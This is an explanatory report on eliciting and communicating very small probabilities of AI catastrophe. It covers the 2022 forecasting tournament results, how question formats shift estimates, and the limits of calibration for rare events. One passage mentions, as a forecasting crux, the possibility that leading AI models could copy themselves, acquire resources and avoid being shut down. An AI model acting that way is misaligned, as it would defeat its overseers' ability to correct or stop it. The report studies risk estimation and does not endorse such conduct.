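# Eliciting and communicating very small probabilities of AI catastrophe

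## What is a very small probability of AI catastrophe?

For several years, researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) kills a large part of humanity. Here, an AI catastrophe means an event in which AI kills at least 10 percent of all people within five years, with human extinction as the extreme case. People who work on AI often call their own estimate p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

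Two people who call the probability of AI catastrophe "effectively zero" may hold very different beliefs, such as one in a thousand and one in a hundred million. Elicitation, the procedure that turns a person's belief into a stated number, is difficult for probabilities this small, and researchers have little experience with it. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the largest forecasting tournament on such risks, says that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20 and 80 percent. For rarer events, he says, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

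### Degrees of belief, and five ways to write them

A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. It can't be estimated from repeated trials, as a coin's chance of landing heads can, because nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. A bet shows what the number means. If you put the event at 2 percent, you should be indifferent between a prize that depends on it and the same prize in a lottery where 2 of 100 tickets win. The bet is imaginary, since a catastrophe would leave people dead or in no state to enjoy the prize. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either having made an arithmetical mistake. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, adds that the uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance and only to a small extent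 randomness like that of dice.

The same probability can be written in several ways. A percentage gives the chances in a hundred. A frequency gives the number of times the event happens in a fixed number of imagined cases, such as a billion. The 1-in-X format keeps the count at one and varies the total. Odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here in base 10, so multiplying the odds by ten adds one to the log-odds. For 2 percent, the odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49, and the log-odds are −1.69.

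| Percentage | 1 in X | Frequency per billion | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 50 | 20,000,000 | 1 to 49 | −1.69 |
| 0.38% | 1 in 263 | 3,800,000 | 1 to 262 | −2.42 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million | 33 | 1 to 29,999,999 | −7.48 |

As an event gets rarer, its odds and probability become almost the same number, so the base-10 log-odds of a 1 in 10,000 probability are −4.00 to two decimal places. Very small probabilities written as percentages contain long strings of zeros that readers have to count.

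The choice of scale affects which differences look large. Moving from 50 to 51 percent and moving from one in a million to 1 percent are both changes of about one percentage point, but the first raises the base-10 log-odds from 0 to 0.017, while the second raises them from −6 to about −2. The log scale reflects how much evidence each change requires. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, a new observation multiplies the odds by a factor equal to how many times likelier the observation is if the event is coming than if it is not. Moving from 50 to 51 percent requires a factor of about 1.04, while moving from one in a million to 1 percent requires observations whose factors multiply to about 10,000.

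A probability of exactly zero cannot be placed on this scale, because its logarithm is minus infinity and no finite amount of evidence could raise it. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 participants in the tournament that Karger helped run nevertheless put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

### What event, by when, and on what conditions?

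A probability of AI catastrophe means little unless the catastrophe is defined. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. When Karger's team reviewed earlier estimates of AI risk, they found definitions ranging from AI annoying people to AI ending the species. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team then spent around six months writing definitions, and that forecasters received about three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe from AI.

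Even "global catastrophe" has no settled threshold. *Extinction of the human species* lists one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10 percent of the world's population. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1 percent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year. Raising the threshold to 10 percent lowers the rate to about 0.2 percent a year. AI caused none of these events, but two people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe can likewise differ tenfold because they assume different death tolls.

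The word "existential" brings its own trouble. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the obvious definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, and rejects it. Many writers also count outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the two ideas apart with some simple probability. Let C be a specified catastrophe and E an existential outcome, which may be extinction, the permanent loss of civilization's capacities or the permanent loss of meaningful human control. Then

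P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The last term is there because people could lose control gradually, through changes in institutions, without mass death. A low estimate for a catastrophe therefore does not limit how high the estimate for an existential outcome can be, although it very nearly does for extinction alone.

The deadline matters just as much. Suppose someone in 2022 gives a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving all 78 years is (1 − *r*)^78. Setting that equal to 0.9962 gives a yearly risk of about 0.0049 percent, or 1 in 20,500. Dividing 0.38 percent by 78 gives almost the same answer because the risk is small. Division is less accurate for larger probabilities. A 12 percent risk over the same period is 1 in 611 a year by the formula and 1 in 650 by division.

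When people estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, they most often leave out the conditions. They may be assuming that governments will do nothing new about AI, that governments will respond sensibly, or that AI as capable as people will arrive by some date. Someone who thinks such AI is far off can give a tiny overall probability and still think the AI would be very dangerous.

### Why a factor of ten matters

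Probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30 million both sound like "almost certainly not," but they imply very different numbers of expected deaths. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, 0.38 percent to about 30 million, 1 in 10,000 to 800,000 (the population of a large city), and 1 in 30 million to about 270 (the passengers on one airliner).

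Expected deaths are an average over possible futures, weighted by probability, so the 30 million figure is not a prediction that 30 million people will die. It combines a small chance that AI kills everybody with a large chance that it causes no deaths on this scale. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, and each figure would be ten times smaller for a catastrophe that only just meets the 10 percent threshold. Even so, it shows why an error of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) is serious. At a probability of about 0.38 percent, such an error changes expected deaths from 30 million to either 3 million or 300 million.

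### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect these numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts on long-run risks and 89 superforecasters, according to the organizers' count quoted in tastylive's *Fight Club*. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, such as foreign elections or the price of gold over the next year or two.

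Participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. The organizers asked for written reasons throughout and collected more than five million words of them.

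Hadshar and the institute report the median answers on AI. "Catastrophe" was defined as it is at the start of this section, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
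| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the forecasts for 2100, which get most of the attention, the experts' probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', and their probability of catastrophe is between five and six times as high. For extinction by 2030, the ratio is 200 to 1. As the deadline moves later, the gap between the two groups grows in percentage points but shrinks in orders of magnitude.

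The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is 18 percent of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25 percent. These ratios give only a rough idea of where the groups disagree, because medians on separate questions need not come from the same people. But the groups seem to differ much more on whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity than on how likely a disaster of that size would be to lead to extinction.

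The table also shows that a constant yearly risk of 1 in 20,500 doesn't fit any part of the century well. The differences between the superforecasters' columns imply a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 8 million up to 2030, 1 in 67,000 from then until 2050, and 1 in 14,000 for the rest of the century.

After the tournament, the organizers asked forecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can replace human labor entirely) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied had originally given a median probability of 0.225 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Under the new assumption they gave 1 percent, and 3 percent for extinction by 2200. The AI experts went from 2 percent to 6 percent for 2100. Hadshar points out that the wording changed a little between the two sets of questions, which may explain part of the rise. A rise is what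 one would expect if some of the superforecasters' low numbers reflect doubt that such AI will arrive soon.

It is unclear how much weight to give the medians. The "AI experts" were about 30 people, and they were not a random sample of the field. In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that 51 percent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters earned that title on questions with horizons of up to two years. The tournament's results so far do not settle the matter either, because Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy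 on the questions resolved so far and views on long-term risk.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of argument, although the organizers paid participants to be persuasive. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, when any embarrassment over a wrong forecast was decades away. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

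### Skeptics and concerned

One possible explanation was that people in the tournament had not engaged with each other properly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a much smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed. The group had eleven "skeptics," nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, all experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

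The event was again slightly different. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept either the human population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

At the start, the skeptics' median estimate was 0.10 percent and the concerned group's was 25 percent, a 250-fold difference. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent, still about a 167-fold difference. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8 percent in base-10 log-odds, from 2.5 to 2.3. Many participants did not credit the arguments for their change of mind. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates pointed instead to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI after the release of GPT-4.

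The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That expected change is small, but a positive finding would move the skeptics much more. They thought it had only about a 1 percent chance, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, about one unit in base-10 log-odds.

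The two camps' broader forecasts were closer than their headline numbers. Both gave around a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the medians were 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned. So much of the 250-fold difference is about timing and which event is being forecast. The skeptics also didn't regard their own figures as reassuring, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

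### A milder catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports much larger numbers from a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons after each round, and may revise their own answers. This study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to weapons. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030.

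Assuming companies and governments carry on as before, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, that estimate fell to 12 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent.

The gap between this estimate and the superforecasters' 0.01 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030 may be mostly a matter of definition. The Delphi study counted an event as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The XPT's threshold is about 800 million deaths. The COVID-19 pandemic would easily meet the Delphi definition but fall far short of the XPT's, and a financial loss could meet the Delphi definition without a single death.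 A person could therefore consistently assign 20 percent to a catastrophe under the Delphi definition and 0.01 percent to one under the XPT's.

Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few high answers can pull up, whereas the XPT figures are medians. Between 34 and 163 specialists in each risk rated it, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. The 24 probabilities cannot be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap, and the researchers did not ask for that chance directly. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, which seems right.

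### Respondents who do not think the risk is small

Many informed people reject the low numbers, even for the most severe outcomes. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so a sizable minority must have answered far above the median. The question had no deadline and covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so we should expect higher answers than the XPT's.

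In the same study, the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. People who attend such an event are not typical, and both the wording and the answer format had changed, but their median estimate was far from "very small".

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) posed the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than that of the human experts. This agreement is doubtful evidence for the estimate, since models trained on much the same text can agree without having independent grounds.

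The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute surveys in waves, is probably the most useful new source for comparison with the XPT. In the ninth wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, first from any source and then as a direct result of AI. The XPT used the same death threshold, so these answers, unlike the Delphi results, can be compared directly with its 2022 figures.

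## Does the form of the question change the answer?

Two surveys can ask about the same death toll and deadline and get very different answers because they ask people to write the probability in different ways. The organizers of the XPT learned this from a public survey they ran alongside the tournament, for which they recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the respondents came largely from the UK and the US and answered a subset of the XPT's questions. The respondents' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent from any cause and 2 percent from AI.

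Both of these medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wondered whether the team had learned anything by asking the other two groups. The team then asked people from the same sample again, this time showing them ten reference events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

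| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with reference events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For AI, the median was almost six orders of magnitude lower in the second survey, even though that survey included no new information about AI. By comparison, the experts' and superforecasters' medians on the same question differ by less than one order of magnitude.

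The ratio of the two risks changed little, however. AI accounted for 40 percent of the median for all extinction risk in the first survey and 50 percent in the second. The comparison is rough, but respondents seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, though not of how large any of these risks is.

### Separating the format from the examples

The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which one lowered the answers. The respondents had also answered the question before, and may have taken seeing it again below a list of very rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

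Researchers would need four groups to separate the effect of the format from that of the rare examples, with each format tried with and without those examples. Readers of the results proposed something close to this. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning. Another would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a group of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the second group still put X in the millions, the format would be responsible.

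The format alone could plausibly change the answer. A person who answers in whole percentages can't go below 1 percent without writing zero. The 1-in-X format doesn't allow zero, so a respondent who thinks extinction is impossible has to pick some very large X. High probabilities are awkward in this format, since 70 percent is 1 in 1.43 and 99 percent is 1 in 1.01. Someone who sees a blank after "1 in" may reasonably conclude that the researcher expects a small probability.

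The two formats also lead to different mistakes. A person unsure what to type in a percentage box might be off by a percentage point or two, which is a huge error if they actually believe the probability is one in a million. In the other format, the likely mistake is writing too many or too few zeros, which can make the answer far too high or too low.

The most relevant experiments are in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015). A risk ladder lists hazards in order of likelihood, and researchers had mostly studied it as a way to explain risks to people. These three experiments tested it as an aid for people making their own estimates of unlikely hazards. Some participants answered as "1 in x" and others as "x in 100,000," among other scales. The choice of scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and showing people a ladder or a set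 of comparison risks did not weaken the effect.

Separately, the comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, with less effect on estimates for more common hazards. So both parts of the XPT follow-up could have contributed to the drop. But the hazards in these experiments had real frequencies to check estimates against, and we can't determine from these results how much of a 600,000-fold change came from each part.

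### Earlier experiments on causes of death

Psychologists found large format effects decades earlier. Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked people how deadly various illnesses and accidents were, using four mathematically equivalent formats. People who estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die gave an average answer of 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated the total number of deaths. Their average answer worked out to about 6 deaths per 100,000 patients, so the change in wording lowered the estimate more than sixtyfold. People still put the illnesses in a similar order under all four formats, much as the public's view of AI relative to other extinction risks held when the format changed in the XPT survey.

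In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues tested how a single reference event affects estimates. Participants estimated how many Americans die each year from each of about forty causes. The researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill about 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution kills about 1,000. Both figures were accurate, but the second group's estimates were lower by a factor of roughly two to five for most causes.

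These effects are far smaller than the one in the XPT survey, perhaps because people know something about influenza and car accidents. They have had the flu and know others who have, so an answer implying that one patient in ten dies would strike them as absurd. Nobody has comparable experience of human extinction, so little prevents an answer from shifting by several more orders of magnitude.

### What the respondents may have meant

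One explanation for the low answers is anchoring, the tendency for estimates to move toward a number people have just seen. The respondents had just read about events with probabilities of one in hundreds of thousands or millions, and their answers were in the same range. Karger's team tested this by removing the lowest-probability events from the list and asking again. Several respondents chose the lowest probability on the new list. Karger didn't say in the interview how many did this, so it's unclear how much they affected the median. But if a person's estimate of AI risk goes up because someone shortened a list of unrelated accidents, the estimate is weak evidence about the actual risk.

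Anchoring may also distort the percentages. People mostly see percentages in settings such as election forecasts, where they run from about 5 to 95, so 1 percent already feels like the bottom of the scale. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his paraphrase, she told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI, then put the chance at around 15 percent. That is a strange number for an optimist to give, which suggests that even people who work with risk professionally may use low percentages to mean "probably not," though she may have meant 15 percent literally.

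Some experimental evidence supports the idea that vague beliefs produce percentages that are too high. Haase (2017), in *Measurement in Research on Perceptions of Probability and Risk*, ran three experiments in which people watched events happen at frequencies between 10 and 90 percent and then judged how likely they were. Haase deliberately made the frequencies hard to take in. In one experiment, people's percentage estimates moved strongly toward the middle of the scale, which for a rare event means upward. But none of the events was rarer than 10 percent, so applying the finding to one in a million is a big extrapolation.

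Asking about a risk may also inflate people's estimates of it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that found people tend to give probabilities close to zero too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and to underweight or ignore them otherwise. For example, someone who had never thought about AI killing everybody might act as if the probability were zero, then answer 2 percent when surveyed.

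Some respondents may have had no number in mind. They may have thought only that extinction from AI was very unlikely, and picked the answer that meant "very unlikely" on whatever scale they were given. On a percentage scale that might be 1 or 2 percent, and on a list of reference events it would be the last item. Karger says the people who chose the lowest number might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to tell the researchers that the risk is very low.

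This last explanation fits the evidence best. It accounts for the people whose answers followed the bottom of the list, and it would also explain why the comparison between AI and other risks stayed the same when the numbers changed. If it's right, neither 2 percent nor 1 in 30 million is the public's real estimate, and quoting either as such would be a mistake.

The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, even though respondents had more information when they gave it. The 2015 experiments offer some support for preferring it, since comparison risks reduced overestimates there, but those hazards were already known to be rare. The survey was meant to find out whether extinction from AI is rare too. If the true probability were 5 percent, a list of freak accidents would have moved people's estimates away from it.

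The reference events are also unlikely only for a given individual, while extinction would be a single event that happens to everyone or to no one. A newborn's chance of becoming president is tiny because there are so many newborns, even though somebody is almost certain to become president. Lightning also kills people regularly, though it is unlikely to kill any given person. Respondents could easily miss this difference, and those who compared extinction with lightning may have been comparing a risk to the whole world with a risk to one person.

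### Are experts affected too?

Critics of the XPT soon asked whether its headline numbers also depended on the format of the question. One argued that if a change of format can move people's answers from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, the median AI expert might have said 1 in 50,000 in another format.

They also pointed to the background material that participants received, which listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk. Four were exactly 5 percent, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05 percent. One participant suspected that many people treated the highest published estimates, around 10 percent, as the extreme position and didn't want to go above them. Before any discussion with other participants, the experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6 percent, close to the most common number on the list.

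A member of the institute's staff, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably mattered less in the tournament than in the public survey, because most of the experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The critics accepted that the effect would be smaller but pointed out that even if it were a thousand times smaller than among the public, it would still be a factor of 600.

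The tournament's results make it unlikely that the percentage format kept forecasters between 1 and 99 percent. The superforecasters saw the same list of earlier forecasts, yet their initial median was 0.5 percent, a tenth of the list's most common figure. Both groups also gave forecasts far below 1 percent when the deadline was 2030. However, these results don't show that the forecasters would have given the same answers in the 1-in-X format.

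Karger is somewhat reassured that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier studies. If those studies also asked for percentages, the similarity is less reassuring, because both sets of estimates would share any bias from the format.

AI experts' answers depend on the form of the question in at least one related case. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would reach various abilities. Some questions gave a probability, such as 50 percent, and asked for the year by which the event would be that likely. Others gave a number of years, such as 25, and asked for the probability. The answers should agree, because someone who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance of happening within 25 years should answer "25 years" to the first kind of question and "50 percent" to the second. The researchers found differences between the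 two framings in every prediction question and in their pilot studies.

The survey team dealt with this by averaging the results of the two framings. That works tolerably well when the answers are close, but it would not help with the XPT's public survey. The ordinary average of 2 percent and 1 in 30 million is 1 percent, while averaging the logarithms gives about 1 in 39,000. These results differ by a factor of almost 400, and there's no obvious reason to believe either.

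As of Karger's interview in September 2024, his team had not tested the reference events and the 1-in-X format on superforecasters or experts. Those groups' estimates probably depend less on the form of the question than the public's do, but how much less is unknown until someone runs that test.

### Better ways to ask

Karger still expects reference events to help if they cover the whole range of probabilities, and he demonstrated the idea during the interview. He asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given person in the US will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. Karger then told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000.

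Rodriguez reasoned that lightning rarely kills people now, while allergies to stings are somewhat more common, so stings should be the more common cause of death. She changed her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger suggested bicycle accidents as a second comparison, and she agreed that these must kill more people than stings do. He then told her the answer, around 1 in 50,000. Her first guess had been too low by a factor of at least 20, and her second by a factor of 1.4.

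The example shows that a reference event can do more than pull an estimate toward itself. Rodriguez's new estimate went well past the lightning figure because she knew something about both causes of death and could work out which was more common. Karger cautioned that one success doesn't show that the method works on average. The method would be harder to use for AI, because people disagree about the facts they would need for the comparison.

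The risks on such a list also have to cover the same time period as the question. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, puts an American's annual risk of death from terrorism at 1 in 3.5 million for the years 1970 to 2007. Over 78 years, that rate would add up to about 1 in 45,000. A respondent who is thinking about extinction by 2100 but sees only the yearly figure is comparing a risk over decades with a risk over one year.

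Another approach is to ask only for comparisons. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to borrow a technique from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive things like brightness and weight. Forecasters would say whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of a lightning strike, and further comparisons could narrow the range. If the reference events were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from certainty to one in a billion, four comparisons that each halved the range would narrow it from nine orders of magnitude to about half of one.

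This uses the kind of judgment that held up best in both Fischhoff and MacGregor's experiment and the XPT's public survey. It also lets researchers catch contradictions. A person who rates AI extinction as less likely than death by lightning, but more likely than something ten times as common as lightning, has no settled estimate. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters can avoid such contradictions when they have a reason to try.

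In the discussion under Morris's post, a reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. Forecasters would decide whether the probability lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, then choose a number within that range. They wouldn't need to know anything about lightning to do this. But the list of ranges has to end somewhere, and people who only mean "very unlikely" may again choose the last one. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1 percent for all biological risks and 0.8 percent for natural pandemics would see that this makes natural pandemics 80 percent of the total, and could then change either number.

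A logarithmic scale has a similar problem. On a ten-centimeter line marked from 0 to 100 percent, all probabilities below 1 percent have to fit into the first millimeter. On a logarithmic line that runs from certainty down to one in a billion, they take up seven-ninths of the length, which leaves plenty of room to tell them apart. But someone who has no idea and marks the middle would be answering 50 percent on the first line and about 1 in 32,000 on the second.

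There is also some evidence against using lines at all. In another experiment, with 373 participants, Haase compared five formats: a seven-point scale made of words, an eleven-point scale that combined words and numbers, a line to mark, frequencies and percentages. Haase controlled the true probabilities, and so could tell errors of perception from errors caused by the format. Frequencies and percentages, the two formats in which people wrote their own numbers, were more sensitive to real differences and more accurate than the other three. But a finer scale helps only people whose beliefs are precise enough to use it. In the later experiments, when people had only a hazy impression of the frequencies, percentages lost their advantage in sensitivity over the seven-point scale.

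Researchers usually fix an outcome, such as 800 million deaths, and ask forecasters for its probability. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the reverse, in which the researcher names a probability and the forecaster supplies the outcome. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1 percent chance that AI kills more than 20 million people within five years, and a 0.1 percent chance that it kills more than a billion. The forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 800 million must then lie between 0.1 and 1 percent, and is probably only a little above 0.1 percent, since 800 million is close to a billion.

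With this method, forecasters don't have to fit their beliefs into categories someone else chose. They also have to consider disasters of different sizes, which the XPT didn't require. Vasco Grilo, another reader of Morris's post, noted that the tournament asked about the deaths of 10 percent of humanity and about a world population below 5,000, with nothing in between. A population that small means that 99.99994 percent of people die. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99 to 99.99 percent, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors and is presumably much more likely.

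But with this method, forecasters name an outcome for a given probability rather than a probability for a given outcome, and the 2017 survey of AI researchers found that this sort of reversal changes people's answers. The method may also be hard to use for very small risks. A forecaster who can't tell one in a million from one in a billion will find it no easier to name the death toll that has a one-in-a-million chance.

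Asking people to show their beliefs graphically, instead of using the standard method of asking for numbers, may help. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014) compared the two methods. Ordinary people gave more accurate answers with the graphical one, and irrelevant details of presentation seemed to affect their answers less. However, the study tested whole distributions, not rare catastrophes, and a graphical method limits how small a probability people can show. If they build the distribution from 100 tokens, for example, the smallest nonzero probability they can show is 1 percent.

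Researchers can compare all these methods on rare events whose frequency they already know. In the 2024 interview, Karger described a large experiment, directed by Pavel Atanasov, that does this. Participants might estimate the chance of being killed by lightning or by a falling refrigerator, with different people answering in different formats, and the researchers could then check the estimates against official records. Early results suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers, but only a few hundred people had taken part, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would hold. He also said it was unclear whether people estimate very small probabilities better by thinking hard or by giving the first number that comes to mind.

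A format that works for lightning deaths, which have a long record, may still fail for AI extinction, which has no record. Karger hopes to approach the harder question in stages. Forecasters could start with the chance that lightning kills someone this year, then estimate the chance that it kills a random person 50 years from now. The record is still useful for the later question, but less so because technology may have changed the risk. If a format kept working as the record became less useful, there would be more reason to trust it on questions with no record.

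## How accurate are forecasts below 1 percent?

Researchers usually check a forecaster by gathering many forecasts with about the same probability and counting how often the events happened. This method works poorly below 1 percent, because almost none of the events happen whether the forecaster is good or bad.

Suppose a forecaster gives very low probabilities to a set of unrelated events, and none of them happens. If each event really had a 1 percent chance, the probability that none of *n* events would happen is 0.99^*n*. It takes 299 events for that probability to fall below 5 percent, the usual cutoff for rejecting a hypothesis. For other small probabilities, the number of events required is about 3 divided by the probability of each event.

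| True rate to rule out | Questions needed if no event happens |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

A forecaster who answered ten questions a day would need about 820 years to answer 3 million. Even if all 172 questions in the XPT had been about very unlikely events and none of those events had happened, the true rate could have been as high as 1.7 percent.

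Exposing a bad forecaster is easier than confirming a good one. A forecaster might say "one in a million" about each of 1,000 independent events that really have a 1 in 1,000 chance. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them happens, which would be strong evidence against the forecaster, because the chance would be only 0.1 percent if the forecasts were right. But there is also a 37 percent chance that none of them happens and the forecaster looks fine.

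### Questions that share a cause

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose that 300 questions come in 30 groups of ten, and that within each group either all the events happen or none do. There are only 30 independent outcomes, so a run with no events rules out only rates above about 9.5 percent. Questions about AI are probably correlated too, since test scores, job losses and cyberattacks all depend partly on how fast the models improve.

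Shared causes also make it harder to tell which forecaster is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether all later flips have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Three forecasters predict every flip before seeing any. One always gives heads a 50 percent chance, which is the right forecast given what they know, while the others always say two-thirds and one-third. After many flips, one of the two who bet on the hidden coin will almost certainly have the best score, and the well-calibrated forecaster will come second. In a tournament about AI, the shared cause might be whether progress speeds up, and someone could score well on dozens of questions by guessing that correctly.

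### Calibration in the Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence on calibration comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that identified the first superforecasters and won a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. On average, people were 65.4 percent sure of the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time.

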